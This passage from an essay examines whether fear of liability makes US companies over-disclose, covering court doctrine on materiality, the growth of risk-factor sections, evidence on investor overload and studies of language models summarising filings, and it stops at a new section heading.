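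| *Vento* (2017) | An adviser's financing fee, which readers had to calculate from two filings | Inadequate; the court stopped the vote |

In *Vento*, the company argued that shareholders could have worked out the fee themselves. One document had a table listing $14.025 million in financing fees, and another disclosed, about 100 pages in, that the adviser's affiliate was providing 40 per cent of the loans. Multiplying the two gives about $5.6 million. The judge replied that shareholders should be able to find an adviser's possible conflicts of interest "in plain English in one place".

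*Columbia Pipeline*, decided two weeks earlier, looks hard to reconcile with this. Greco explains that the adviser in that case owned more of its client than of the buyer, so the judge saw no material conflict to disclose. The courts seem to care a lot about how important a fact is, and will accept a minor detail being disclosed in an obscure place.

In Marshall's account of over-disclosure, managers add trivia because they are afraid. These cases suggest a second motive. A board that wants a merger to go through may benefit if shareholders overlook its adviser's fee, and every extra page makes that more likely. Raising the threshold for materiality does nothing about this, because it limits only what companies must disclose, and they can still add as much trivia as they like.

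The buried facts doctrine addresses over-disclosure, at least in principle. It treats a fact as missing if a reasonable reader would probably not find or understand it, even though the company technically disclosed it. Courts don't have to establish why the company wrote the document that way, which is useful because a 300-page document written out of fear can look just like one written to hide something. A nervous manager therefore can't count on a mass of detail as a defence.

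The doctrine is probably a weak deterrent, though. Greco calls it "seldom-invoked", and the companies in his account usually won. He advises lawyers to explain every material fact under a suitable heading in the main text and again in any summary, which makes the important facts easier to find but the document longer.

### What a very large company can leave out

The "would" test can also lead to too little disclosure. In *Too Big to Disclose* (2017), the law professor George Georgiev argues that because materiality is relative to a company's size, very large companies may lawfully omit matters that are large in absolute terms. He calls these gaps materiality blind spots.

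In *Basic*, the Court told judges to assess the magnitude of an event "in light of the totality of the company activity". It also quoted Judge Friendly's remark that being bought out is the most important event in a small corporation's life. Suppose two companies each expect to pay $400 million to settle a lawsuit. If one earns $1 billion a year, the settlement is 40 per cent of its annual profit, and failing to disclose it would be reckless. If the other earns $100 billion, the settlement is 0.4 per cent, and its lawyers could reasonably conclude that it would not change any investor's mind about the shares.

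They may be right from the investor's point of view. But customers, employees or regulators could learn a good deal from the same settlement about how the company behaves, and the test counts only what matters to a reasonable investor. Investors can also lose out if a company treats many such matters separately. For example, ten settlements of this size would cost the larger company 4 per cent of its annual profit.

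A fixed dollar threshold would close the gap, but if the larger company had to disclose everything that would be material to the smaller one, its shareholders could face hundreds of minor items, which is the result Marshall feared. The SEC could instead write narrower rules that require specific facts from every company, as Marshall suggested for the purchases of National's stock. Those rules could cover the few absolute amounts worth knowing without lowering the threshold for everything else.

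### Where the argument still works

Apart from isolated complaints of the kind in *Matrixx*, the argument works best for companies when they have described something fairly and shareholders want more of the detail behind it. In *Kuebler v. Vectren Corp* (2021), the proxy statement for a merger left out two sets of figures behind the financial adviser's valuation. These were Vectren's forecast cash flow for each year from 2018 to 2027 and separate projections for its three main lines of business. The shareholders suspected that the adviser had undervalued the company and wanted to check its work. The Seventh Circuit, which had favoured "might" in *TSC*, upheld the dismissal of their claim because they had not adequately alleged that the omissions were material or had caused them a loss.

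The Fourth Circuit took a similar view in June 2023. According to the legal commentary site Mondaq, the court ruled that if a proxy statement summarised the adviser's work thoroughly and accurately, shareholders could not win by speculating that they "might" have found cash flow projections helpful. Delaware's courts apply the same idea to valuations that compare a company with its competitors. According to Greco, the proxy statement must name the competitors but need not give every figure the bank used for each.

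Ten years of cash flow figures would fit in one row of a table and would not have overwhelmed shareholders. The overload argument applies to these cases only because a right to every figure needed to redo the valuation would force companies to print something close to the bank's whole spreadsheet. It is reasonable to refuse that when the summary is fair, but overload is a much weaker excuse if the missing figure would show that the summary is misleading, which is what Northway said about the bank's $3.50 valuation of the warrants.

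## Does fear of liability make companies disclose too much?

Marshall warned in *TSC* that managers who fear liability may bury shareholders in trivia, but he gave no evidence that they do. The best place to look for evidence is the risk factors section of US annual reports. Lawyers write it with lawsuits in mind, it has become one of the longest sections in the report, and the SEC has told companies since 2005 to avoid boilerplate there. Fear of liability is only one possible reason the section has grown. New rules required companies to cover particular subjects, and companies may also copy from their competitors or from their own previous report.

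### How risk factors reached the annual report

Companies used to list risk factors mainly when they offered securities to the public. Two changes in the law spread the practice, as Nelson and Pritchard (2014) explain in *Carrot or Stick?*

In 1995, Congress passed the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act because it worried that class actions, in which one suit covers a large group of shareholders, were discouraging managers from publishing forecasts. The Act gave forecasts a safe harbor, a legal protection that applies if the company identifies the statement as a forecast and accompanies it with "meaningful cautionary statements" about important factors that could make the result differ. Courts have read "accompany" loosely, so a company can list its risks once, in the annual report, and refer to the list in each press release.

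For example, a furniture maker forecasts that sales will grow by 8 per cent, but then a fire closes its main factory and sales fall. Shareholders who bought because of the forecast may sue. If the annual report warned that one factory made most of the company's furniture and that a fire there would cut sales, the company has a good defence.

Listing risks was voluntary until 2005, when the SEC made it compulsory for most public companies by adding Item 1A to Form 10-K, the annual report. Smaller companies remained exempt. Companies had to discuss the most significant factors that could harm their business and report any material changes each quarter. The SEC did not name particular risks, but it asked for plain language and told companies to avoid boilerplate.

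Paul Atkins, then an SEC commissioner and now the agency's chair, supported the rule. In a February 2026 speech, published as *SEC Chair Atkins Discusses the Rise of Texas as a Delaware Rival*, he recalled that he and his colleagues had expected "two or three pages" on what kept management up at night. Large companies now average about 14 pages, according to *Limited Risk Disclosure Updates Despite Political and Economic Volatility* (Kingsley and Jaconi, 2026).

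### Why lawyers add risks and rarely delete them

Managers drafting a proxy statement already have reason to include minor facts, because an extra paragraph costs little compared with a possible lawsuit. The incentive is stronger for risk factors. A warning answers the complaint that management hid the risk and protects the company's forecasts from legal claims. After the first year, the warning costs almost nothing because the lawyer can reuse it.

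Foley & Lardner's *SEC Chair Paul Atkins Pushes Risk Factor Reform* (2026), a law firm's commentary, describes how legal teams advise companies to compile exhaustive lists of generic hazards, from geopolitical tension to natural disasters. The lists help a company defend its forecasts under the 1995 safe harbor and the older "bespeaks caution" doctrine, which lets a court find that the warnings around a forecast kept it from misleading anyone. They also help the company defend against the suits that tend to follow a well-publicised disaster, in which shareholders say it should have warned them.

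A company gains very little by deleting a risk factor. If the danger later materialises, the shareholders' lawyers can point to the year the company removed the warning. Nelson and Pritchard therefore expected companies to keep their risk factors unless they became obviously irrelevant, as warnings about the Year 2000 computer bug did in 2001.

Adding warnings doesn't always protect a company, however. The congressional report on the 1995 Act said boilerplate warnings would not be enough, and in *Asher v. Baxter* (2004), a court ruled against a company whose warnings had stayed the same while its risks changed. Companies do not have to list every risk, or even the one that eventually makes the forecast wrong. A warning can also mislead. *SEC Risk Factor Disclosure Rules* (Kingsley, Solomon and Jaconi, 2021) reports that in 2021 the SEC took action against an educational services provider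 that had described a data breach as a possibility after one had already happened. Fear of liability thus gives lawyers a reason to write specific, current warnings as well as numerous ones. A lawyer who can't tell which kind a court will later care about will probably include both.

Merger proxy statements, the kind of document Marshall was discussing, face a different pressure. Atkins complained in his February speech about suits that lawyers file "seemingly by rote" once a company publishes its proxy materials, hoping the company will pay to settle quickly rather than delay the shareholders' meeting. Even if a suit has almost no chance of succeeding, a board may add a few harmless facts to get rid of it. A 2025 Texas law tries to discourage these suits by denying lawyers' fees in cases that produce only extra disclosures.

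### What made annual reports longer

*The evolution of 10-K textual disclosure* (Dyer, Lang and Stice-Lawrence, 2017) studied 75,991 annual reports that 10,452 companies filed between 1996 and 2013. Over that period, the median report grew from about 23,000 words to almost 50,000. Boilerplate tripled, and so did the wording that companies carried over from the year before.

Larger companies, companies with more lines of business and companies that lose money all write longer reports. But the upward trend in length persisted after the researchers controlled for these differences, and when they followed a constant set of companies. It also persisted when they added measures of litigation risk and several other variables, although missing data cut the sample by almost half.

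They then used a statistical method that sorts words into topics by how often they appear together, leaving a person to name each topic. The researchers labelled one of the 150 topics "risk factors". Its most typical words were "results", "future", "ability", "result" and "adversely", and it included warnings about losing key staff and about hackers, wherever in the report they appeared. Three topics grew far more than the others, each around the time of a new requirement.

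| Topic | Growth in median length, 1996–97 to 2012–13 | New requirement | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair value of assets, and write-downs | 4,317 words | Accounting standard issued in 2006 | Almost all of the growth came from 2007 onwards |
| Internal controls (checks against accounting errors and fraud) | 2,216 words | Sarbanes-Oxley Act | Jumped in 2004 and 2005, then fell |
| Risk factors | 2,093 words | SEC rule of 2005 | Grew slowly, jumped in 2005, then grew slowly again |

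The next fastest-growing topic, customer accounts, added fewer than 600 words. Dyer and colleagues conclude that the three topics account for virtually all of the increase in length, which seems too strong. The three figures add up to about 8,600 words, while the median report grew by about 27,000. Both numbers can be right, because medians of parts need not add up to the median of the whole, but the share that the three topics explain depends on the measure used. Miller (2017), in *Discussion of "the evolution of 10-K textual disclosure"*, also advised readers not to draw strong conclusions from any single finding in the study.

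The timing is more persuasive, especially for internal controls. Text on that topic peaked at about 3,900 words in 2006, then fell to about 2,100 by 2008 after a new auditing standard let auditors combine two reports into one. Companies and their auditors were evidently willing to cut a lot of text when a rule change made it unnecessary.

This evidence makes specific disclosure requirements the strongest alternative to fear of liability as an explanation for longer reports, but it doesn't rule fear out. Controlling for litigation risk can show whether companies at higher risk of a lawsuit write longer reports. If almost every company's lawyers feared lawsuits throughout the period, the control would not detect it, but that fear could still have determined how much each company wrote in response to a new rule. The 2005 rule explains why nearly every company had a risk section afterwards, but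 it doesn't explain the length well, because the SEC asked only for the most significant risks.

Dyer and colleagues also examined 16,038 annual reports from companies outside the United States and found almost nothing on risk factors or internal controls, with no increase over time. This fits their view that American rules drove the growth. But the United States also has unusually active shareholder litigation, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the rules from that of the lawsuits.

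### Companies that expect lawsuits

Nelson and Pritchard came closer to isolating the effect of liability, because they compared companies that faced different chances of a lawsuit under the same rules. They estimated each company's yearly risk of a securities fraud class action and drew two random samples. The 181 high-risk companies had ranked in the top 10 percent for litigation risk in at least one year between 1996 and 2004, and the 112 low-risk companies had never ranked above the bottom 60 percent. Nelson and Pritchard then followed both groups' risk-factor disclosures through 2010. They published the study in the *Journal of Empirical Legal Studies* in 2016 and reported the same pattern as in their 2014 working paper.

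Before 2005, companies could choose whether to list risks, and the main legal reward for doing so was the safe harbor. Companies that expected a lawsuit had much more to gain from it. The median high-risk company wrote 265 words on risk factors in 1996, rising steadily to 6,602 by 2010. The median low-risk company never wrote more than 600 words while the list was voluntary. Its word count rose sharply when the SEC made the list compulsory, but typically stayed below half the high-risk figure.

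This is good evidence that litigation risk makes companies write more, but it is less clear that they write more trivia. Nelson and Pritchard measured recycling by splitting each company's text into overlapping runs of three words and calculating what share of all the runs in two consecutive years' texts appeared in both. The median was about 0.61 for high-risk companies and 0.77 for low-risk ones, where 1 would mean no change, so the high-risk companies revised their warnings more. They also wrote more readable warnings while the list was voluntary.

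High-risk companies' warnings were also more informative in those years. If a high-risk company wrote more about its risks than its size and other features would predict, its share price tended to be more volatile over the following year. Low-risk companies showed no such pattern. The differences in revision, readability and informativeness largely disappeared after 2005, if the transitional year is excluded.

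Before 2005, the companies most afraid of lawsuits wrote the most text about risk factors, and that text was more specific to the year and gave investors more information about what was coming. Marshall's argument implies that these companies should have produced the most useless text. One reason they didn't may be that the safe harbor protects companies that give "meaningful" warnings, so padding wasn't enough for a company that feared a lawsuit. Marshall was thinking of liability for leaving something out, where padding is an easier defence.

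The comparison has limits because companies were not randomly assigned to the two groups. Those at high risk of litigation were bigger, grew faster and restructured more often, so perhaps they simply had more to warn about. Nelson and Pritchard controlled for these features and found only a weak correlation between a company's litigation risk and how risky its shares later proved to be. That makes it less likely that litigation risk simply reflects business risk.

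They also found that a rise in litigation risk led companies to write more, mainly those already at high risk, although the statistical evidence for that group was weak. A fall in risk had no detectable effect. If companies don't cut text when their legal risk falls, the higher threshold in *TSC* can at best slow the growth of the document.

Researchers at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology found more signs that managers see risk factors as protection. According to a summary by HKUST (2022), they compared companies that had listed risks before 2005 with companies that started only when the SEC required it. The late starters then published more forecasts, apparently because their managers now thought forecasts were less likely to lead to a lawsuit. Investors may therefore get more forecasts in return for reading a longer list of risks.

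### Copying last year's text, or a competitor's

Risk factors sections repeat much of the previous year's text. Dyer and colleagues found that 86 per cent of the words in the median company's risk factors section were in sentences that repeated a phrase of eight words or more from the previous year's report, compared with 67 per cent for the report as a whole. The text is also vague, with about 14 specific terms, such as names, dates or amounts, per 1,000 words, compared with 51 in the median report.

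Over-disclosure may have more to do with habit than fear. In the spring of 2025, the United States announced sweeping tariffs, and several trading partners responded with their own. Kingsley and Jaconi checked the next quarterly reports of 427 companies in the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, and found that 333 reported no changes to their risk factors. Some had probably covered tariffs in annual reports filed shortly before. Others may have relied on a years-old sentence about "changes in trade policy" that was broad enough not to need updating.

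There is less evidence that companies copy from one another. In his July 2026 *Remarks by Chair Atkins on Disclosure Reform and Shareholder Proposal Policy*, Atkins mentioned hearing that companies include some disclosures simply because a peer does, but he gave no data. Nelson and Pritchard's three-word measure gives some indirect evidence against the idea. When they compared one company's risk factors with another's, the average score was 0.02, and 99 per cent of the pairs scored 0.07 or less, which suggests that companies hardly ever borrow each other's wording.

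Companies could still borrow each other's subjects. A lawyer who notices that three competitors warn about a lithium shortage might write about it in new words, and the three-word measure would not detect the borrowing. Nelson and Pritchard also chose their companies at random from all industries, so few of the pairs would have been direct competitors.

Either kind of copying is hard to separate from fear of liability. A company will look careless in court if it omits a risk that all its rivals mention, or if it drops a warning just before the event it warned about. Statistics on how much text companies repeat can't show whether they repeat it out of laziness or fear.

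### The summary rule of 2020

The SEC tried to shorten the risk factor section of company filings in 2020. It told companies to disclose "material" risks instead of the "most significant" ones. Companies had to group their risks under headings, with any generic ones at the end. If the section ran to more than 15 pages, the company had to add a summary of no more than two pages. The SEC thought some companies would shorten the section to avoid writing a summary.

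Kingsley and colleagues compared 439 S&P 500 companies' first reports under the new rule with the previous year's. The risk factor section got longer at 79 per cent of them. Pandemic warnings and the new summaries explain some of the growth, but even excluding the summaries, the average length rose slightly. The average number of separate risks rose only from 30.1 to 30.6. About a third of the companies used a "general risk factors" heading, although the SEC had discouraged them from listing such risks at all. Most of the summaries repeated the headings of the individual risks, often word for word.

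The section has kept growing since. The figures below for the first four years come from the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Largest Companies View AI as a Risk Multiplier* (2024). Those for the fifth year come from Kingsley and Jaconi, who studied a slightly different set of companies.

| Reports filed | Average length of risk factors |
|---|---|
| Before the rule | 12.2 pages |
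| First year | 13.3 pages |
| Second year | 13.6 pages |
| Third year | 13.6 pages |
| Fourth year | 13.7 pages |
| Fifth year | 14.3 pages |

The threshold did lead 32 companies to cut their sections from over 15 pages to 15 or fewer in the first year, and only one of them wrote a summary. Those companies apparently decided they could drop some of their warnings, unless they just tightened the layout. But 28 per cent of companies included a summary by the fifth year, up from 19 per cent in the first.

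The rule slightly increased the cost of a long list of risks by requiring a two-page summary, but it did not change the consequences of leaving a risk out. A lawyer comparing the cost of a summary with the cost of a lawsuit would have kept the long list, as most companies did. Liability may explain why the section stays long, but habit would explain it equally well. The SEC also did not clearly raise the threshold for disclosure, since a risk can be material without being among a company's most significant.

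### The reforms of 2026

In January 2026, Atkins invited comments on reforming Regulation S-K, the SEC's main rules on what companies must disclose apart from their financial statements. According to Jones Day's *SEC Outlines 2026 Disclosure Reform Priorities* (2026), the official in charge of company filings asked people to mark up the text of the rules and send data on the cost of compliance. By July, the agency had received more than 100 letters.

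Several letters asked for what Atkins calls a "materiality overlay", which would let a company omit anything the rules require if it isn't material. In the July speech where he quoted Marshall's avalanche passage, Atkins said the overlay might help but would work only if companies used that freedom. The risk factors section is a discouraging precedent. Since 2020, the rule has required only material risks and discouraged generic ones, yet the section has grown by about two pages.

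Atkins thinks companies, not the SEC's rule, are responsible for the length of the risk factors section. In February, he offered two ideas, depending on what the section is for. If managers write it to inform investors, the SEC or the company could publish a separate list of risks that affect almost every business, such as natural disasters and new legislation. Each annual report could then refer to that list and concentrate on the company's own risks. If lawyers write it to win lawsuits, the SEC could create a safe harbor that protects companies from liability for failing to warn about the effects of well-publicised events that are likely to affect most companies.

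The second idea would test Marshall's premise better than anything the SEC has tried, because it would remove the liability for one class of risk without changing the disclosure rule. If fear keeps the generic warnings in, they should start to disappear. However, the 1995 safe harbor would still reward companies for listing anything that could make a forecast wrong, so cautious lawyers might keep the generic risks unless courts accepted a reference to the general list instead. Companies might also leave the old text in out of habit, as they seem to have done when their own litigation risk fell.

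Foley & Lardner warns that courts could disagree about which events are likely to affect most companies, and that investors could end up less prepared for foreseeable disruptions. It adds that a separate list would help only if investors could easily find it and trusted that nothing useful had been dropped from the reports. A pandemic affects everyone, but it can close a cruise line for a year and leave a software company almost untouched. On a literal reading of Atkins's suggestion, both companies could leave the risk of a pandemic out of their reports, and the cruise line's shareholders would lose a warning they needed.

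Atkins expects market forces to lead companies to disclose whatever else investors want to know, as already happens to some extent when companies publish performance figures that no rule requires. There is some reason to doubt this, because before 2005 low-risk companies were free to tell investors about their risks, and most said very little until the SEC required them to. Nelson and Pritchard concluded that for some companies, voluntary disclosure was no substitute for a rule.

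Disclosure about executive pay may be easier to cut, because companies write much of it to meet detailed requirements. On 13 November 2026, the SEC (2026) proposed that companies describe the pay of only two executives in most cases, the chief executive and the chief financial officer, instead of typically five or more. It would also shorten the list of required discussion topics and simplify the comparison of pay with performance. Companies wrote less about internal controls after 2007, which suggests that they do cut text when it is no longer required.

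In this case it is also easier to see what investors would lose. The proposal would raise the threshold for reporting an executive's perks from $10,000 to $150,000 in total, so $140,000 in private flights could go unreported. That sum is trivial to a company with billions in revenue, but some shareholders would consider the flights a useful clue to how closely the board watches its executives.

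## Does longer disclosure make investors decide worse?

Even if fear of liability does lengthen company reports, Marshall's argument also assumes that the extra length harms readers, which could happen in several ways. Suppose a company adds a sentence about a new lawsuit to page 9 of its 14 pages of risk factors. Investors might never read it, or they might sell only when a newspaper covers the lawsuit months later. They might also decide worse, buying shares they would have refused if the report had been shorter. If the length is to blame, cutting the other pages should help.

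One of these claims can be true without the others. An investor who skips the sentence loses very little if an analyst reads it and the share price falls the same day. An investor who decides badly because the report is confusing won't necessarily decide better if the company deletes half of it.

### Why more information could lead to worse choices

*Blinded by the Light* (Paredes, 2003) brought the psychology of overload into securities law. Paredes, then a law professor and later an SEC commissioner, started from the economist Herbert Simon's observation that people "satisfice", or look for a good enough choice, because they can't work out the best one.

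For example, an investor choosing between two shares cares about growth, debt and lawsuits. She decides how much weight to give each factor and scores both shares out of ten.

| | Growth (40%) | Debt (35%) | Lawsuits (25%) | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share A | 8 | 3 | 4 | 5.25 |
| Share B | 7 | 8 | 7 | 7.35 |

If she does the whole calculation, which psychologists call "weighted adding", she buys B. If she compares only growth, the attribute she cares about most, she buys A, which scores one point higher. Psychologists call this short cut the "lexicographic" strategy.

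The full calculation is easy with six scores, but sixty facts about each of ten companies would mean 600. According to Paredes, people trade accuracy against effort, so they tend to switch to a short cut as the work grows. They also become more selective about what they look at, don't always pick the most relevant parts, and sometimes use less information in total than if they had received less. Their decisions therefore improve with more information up to a point and then get worse. Many of the studies he cites put the turning point between five and ten attributes per choice.

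Marshall worried that trivia would crowd out what matters, but Paredes pointed out that people can suffer from overload even if every fact is material. If that is right, a higher threshold for materiality won't always prevent overload.

Shortcuts don't always lead to a bad choice. If the investor ignored the weights and added up the scores, B would still win by 22 to 15. David Grether, Alan Schwartz and Louis Wilde argued in 1986 that people avoid overload by simplifying in this way. Paredes replied that simplifying may well be the sensible response to a long document, but that the reader might have chosen better with a shorter one. His reply is logically sound, but it doesn't show that shorter documents lead to better choices.

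### Choosing houses and jam

In one experiment that Paredes cites, the marketing researcher Naresh Malhotra asked people in 1982 to choose a house from a set of written descriptions. He varied both the number of houses and the number of features in each description from five to 25. People's choices matched their own stated preferences less often when they had ten or more houses to compare or 15 or more features to consider.

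In a more famous experiment on the number of options, Sheena Iyengar and Mark Lepper set up a tasting booth in a Californian grocery store and offered shoppers either six jams or 24. Sixty per cent of passers-by stopped at the larger display and 40 per cent at the smaller one, but only 3 per cent of those who stopped at the larger display bought a jar, compared with 30 per cent at the smaller one. In 2010, Benjamin Scheibehenne and colleagues pooled 50 experiments on the number of options and found an average effect close to zero, although individual studies differed a lot. The jam experiment also measured whether people bought, which is different from whether they chose well.

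Malhotra's experiment is closer to the question about annual reports, but it still differs in big ways. His participants had to choose from the descriptions in front of them. An investor can search a report for the word "lawsuit", come back to it next week, or buy a fund and never read a report. Each participant also had a best answer, whereas nobody knows which price is right on the day a company files its report.

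Some other experiments Paredes cites had loan officers, auditors or accountants predict bankruptcies, which is closer to what investors do. He also reports that time pressure contributes to overload, which makes the experiments more relevant to proxy statements, since these tend to arrive within the same few months.

Paredes called his proposals tentative in 2003 because the most important question, whether investors were overloaded, was still open. He was more confident after leaving the SEC. In *Information Overload and Mandatory Securities Regulation Disclosure* (2015), he urged the agency to carry out reforms to fix "the overload problem" and saw no good reason to wait. By then, researchers had begun to test what investors learn from the risk factors section.

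### What the market learns from risk factors

Campbell, Chen and colleagues (2013), in *The information content of mandatory risk factor disclosures in corporate filings*, found that risk factors were more than boilerplate. They counted risk-related keywords in the reports that companies filed after the SEC's 2005 rule. Companies that faced more risk disclosed more risk factors, and companies gave more space to the types of risk they were most exposed to. Investors also seemed to use the information, since it was reflected in share volatility, company value and how unequally informed investors were. Campbell and colleagues concluded that the disclosures were useful and that the SEC had been right to require them.

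This is evidence against the strongest version of the overload argument, since investors evidently got some value from a section full of standard wording. It doesn't show that they got as much as they would have from a better section.

Hope, Hu and Lu (2016), in *The benefits of specific risk-factor disclosures*, used an algorithm to score how specific the risk factors in companies' annual reports were. A furniture maker that warns of "disruption at our facilities" would score low, while one that names the factory in Ohio where it makes 70 per cent of its chairs would score higher. After allowing for many other differences between companies, they found that share prices reacted more strongly to reports with more specific risk factors. Companies with more to lose from revealing information to competitors were less specific.

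A stronger reaction suggests that investors learned more, but it doesn't mean that they judged the risk correctly. *How Causal Focus and Specificity in Risk Factor Disclosures Jointly Affect Investor Judgments* describes controlled experiments on the wording of risk warnings. More specific wording made people more willing to invest when the warning focused on what might cause the problem, because the risk felt knowable, but less willing when it focused on the consequences. So an airline that explains in detail why its pilots may strike could look like a better investment than one that explains in detail what a strike would cost, even if the danger is the same.

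The market's response to risk factors may also have faded as the section grew. Most of the early evidence predates the 2008 financial crisis. In *Are Risk Factor Disclosures Still Relevant?*, Beatty, Cheng and Zhang (2019) found that market reactions to unexpected risk disclosures weakened after the crisis.

Marshall would have predicted this, but overload is only one possible explanation. Investors may have stopped reading. Companies may have filled the section with warnings that contained nothing new, leaving even careful readers nothing to react to. Or investors may have become better at learning about the same risks elsewhere before the report came out. Prices would react less in all three cases, so a weaker reaction is only modest evidence that readers were overloaded.

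### Changes that investors noticed late

The best evidence of inattention comes from *Lazy Prices* (Cohen, Malloy and Nguyen, 2020), which used the complete history of US companies' regular quarterly and annual filings. The paper compared the text of each company's report with its earlier ones and sorted companies into "changers", whose reports had changed a lot, and "nonchangers", whose reports were mostly repeated. It then calculated what an investor would have earned by buying the nonchangers and betting against the changers.

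By comparing documents that anyone can download, the investor would have earned up to 1.88 per cent a month more than the portfolio's risk would justify, or over 22 per cent a year. NBER's *Are Investors Inattentive to SEC-Mandated Corporate Reports?*, a summary for general readers, gives a lower range of 0.34 to 0.58 per cent a month, or 4 to 7 per cent a year, when larger companies count for more in the portfolio. Cohen and colleagues reported in an earlier version of the paper that changes to the risk factors and to passages about litigation and top executives best predicted future returns.

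The timing of the profit matters more than its size. Cohen and colleagues found no price movement when companies filed the reports, though prices would have moved then if investors had read and understood the changes. The gains came later, when earnings, news or other events revealed what the new wording had indicated. The changes also predicted some bankruptcies.

This supports the claim that investors react late, and it applies to the whole market, including professionals. It also gives some support to the claim that they decide worse, since people who bought the changers' shares before the bad news came out paid too much.

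The study provides much less evidence that length was the cause. Annual reports were more than six times longer in 2014 than in 1995, according to the NBER, but readers might miss a change just as easily in a short report that stays nearly the same from year to year. Risk factors sections reuse much of the previous year's text, so readers have reason to expect nothing new. A tool that highlights every changed sentence would solve that problem without shortening the report.

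Evidence from quarterly reports fits this explanation. Companies must disclose material changes to their risk factors in these reports, so readers don't have to hunt for the new part in the same way. *The Information Content of Risk Factor Disclosures in Quarterly Reports* found that companies that updated their risk factors had significantly lower share returns around the filing date than those that didn't. Investors seem to have noticed the bad news promptly. The two studies measured different things, so the comparison is only suggestive.

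Other researchers have also found that investors notice changes. *Changes in Risk Factor Disclosures and the Variance Risk Premium* reports that the more a company changed its individual risk factors, the less investors paid for protection against swings in its share price, a sign that they had become less uncertain about it. Gietzmann, Grossetti and Lewis (2026), in *Investor Distraction and Multi-Dimensional Financial Narrative*, found that the complexity of the text affects how and when investors with limited attention adjust prices. Investors notice some changes, but they are probably slower when a change is hard to find or understand.

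### Professionals who read for everyone else

Few people open an annual report when it comes out. In 2017, Tim Loughran and Bill McDonald reported that the average company's report received only about 28 requests from investors on the SEC's website immediately after filing. Requests are an imprecise count of readers, however. Du and Tang (2025), in *Cognitive Load and Information Processing in Financial Markets*, point out that a data vendor may download a file once and serve hundreds of clients with it, while one analyst may request the same file from several addresses. Most individual investors evidently don't read the reports, but they might not open shorter ones either.

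This matters less if other people read the disclosures for investors. An analyst can spend a day on one company's report and publish a two-page note, or a fund manager can read the report and sell, which moves the price for everyone. The judges in *Basic* relied on much the same idea, although a share price is less help to someone voting on a merger.

Many of these professionals say they don't have too much to read. *Disclosure Overload?* (Drake, Hales and Rees, 2019) surveyed a broad group of people who use financial statements in their jobs. A significant share thought overload was a problem, but about twice as many thought it wasn't and wanted companies to disclose more. The CFA Institute, which represents investment professionals, used a survey of investors to challenge the idea of overload in its 2013 report *Financial Reporting Disclosures*. Its head of financial reporting policy, Sandy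 Peters, disputed the idea again after Atkins raised it in December 2025.

The European Accounting Association, a body of academic accountants, reviewed the research for a European consultation on disclosure. It reported that the market as a whole responds positively to more disclosure, even though individuals may feel overloaded.

There are reasons to be a little careful with the survey results. Professionals may be good judges of what they want to read but poor judges of what they miss, and *Lazy Prices* shows that the market missed a lot. They may also have a reason to oppose simpler reports, which might reduce their advantage over ordinary investors. Finally, Drake and colleagues asked about financial statements and their footnotes, which contain far more specific facts than risk factors do. Someone could reasonably want more detail in the accounts and fewer warnings about risks such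 as hurricanes.

Some professionals disagree with the majority. Paredes quotes a research director at Morningstar, the investment research company, who told the SEC in 2002 that one company's 220-page annual report could easily be shorter. A senior manager at Fidelity, a large fund company, complained that analysts covering many companies had so much to sift through that they found it hard to form a correct picture of any one of them.

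### Language models as readers

Software can now summarise a whole report for anyone. In *Bloated Disclosures*, Kim, Muhn and Nikolaev (2023) used GPT-3.5 Turbo, an early ChatGPT model, to summarise disclosures from 2009 to 2020. These were transcripts of conference calls between managers and analysts, and the management discussion and analysis (MD&A), the part of an annual report in which managers explain the results. The sample covered about a fifth of all such documents.

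The summaries were about 25 per cent of the original length for the MD&A and 30 per cent for the calls. Chicago Booth's *How ChatGPT Revealed ‘Bloat’ in Corporate Disclosures* reports that the average MD&A had almost 20,000 words, so someone reading 250 words a minute would need about 20 minutes for the summary and 80 for the original. Kim and colleagues treat the share that the model removes as a measure of "bloat".

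To check whether the summaries had lost anything important, they counted positive and negative words in each version and compared the tone with how the share price moved when the company released the original. The summary's tone explained the price movement better than the full document's. Summaries of positive documents were more positive than the originals, and summaries of negative ones were more negative, perhaps because the model had removed the cautious phrases that companies use to pad both good and bad news.

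For example, critics accused Disney's chief executive of playing down poor results on a conference call in November 2022, and he lost his job two weeks later. The model cut his remarks about a family visit to Disneyland but kept the losses in the company's direct-to-consumer business, which includes streaming. The call had the highest bloat score of any Disney call in the sample.

Some of the period overlaps with the model's training data, so the model might have learned how the share prices moved. The researchers repeated the test on a small set of later documents and found equally strong results. A harder problem is that the test uses the market's immediate reaction as the right answer, and *Lazy Prices* found that the market can miss important changes at first. A summary that missed the same changes would still score well. For example, a model could shorten 14 pages of risk factors accurately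 but leave out the one new sentence about a lawsuit, because nothing in the text marks it as new.

Language models can also fail to find a fact that is there. Du and Tang gave six models 432 questions about numbers in company filings, in twelve formats, and collected 31,104 answers. When the models saw only the parts of the filing that an ordinary keyword search returned, they answered 47.2 per cent of the questions correctly from the evidence. When the researchers gave them exactly the right passage, they answered 99.5 per cent correctly. The models did almost equally well whether that passage was plain text or specially tagged data.

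So the models could read the passages well enough, but the search often failed to retrieve them. The "buried facts" doctrine addresses much the same problem for human readers. Length may be a minor obstacle for a model if the important facts are easy to find. In 2024, companies with longer reports also tended to provide data that was easier for software to access, so the reports that were most tiring for a person were often not the hardest for a machine. But these questions had definite numerical answers, and nobody can look up in the same way whether a warning on page 9 makes a share a bad investment.

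### Would cutting the text help?

The evidence for cutting the text is the weakest. Kim and colleagues found that companies with more bloat had less efficient share prices and bigger gaps in knowledge between investors, even after allowing for how readable the text was. But bloat was also higher when companies had made a loss or their share price had reacted badly. A company's troubles might make its report longer and the company harder to value, and cutting pages wouldn't make its future any clearer.

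Jiang, Lu and Sapra (2024), in *When to force firms to shut up*, modelled a company that can publish either details or a summary. Sophisticated investors understand everything without effort, while unsophisticated ones need effort to understand anything and never fully grasp the details. If unsophisticated investors would understand very little of the details, the company may do better to publish the summary. How often real investors understand so little is an open question.

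Even if investors would benefit from a shorter report, somebody has to decide what to remove. Paredes raised this objection to his own idea in 2003, noting that different readers use different information. If the SEC deletes a requirement, a fund manager who relied on those figures loses them. If company managers choose the cuts, they may remove embarrassing information first. A language model can give readers a short version while the company still has to publish the long one. If the summary leaves out something important, another investor or a better model can still find it in the full report.

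## Do people rubber-stamp AI agents' approval requests?

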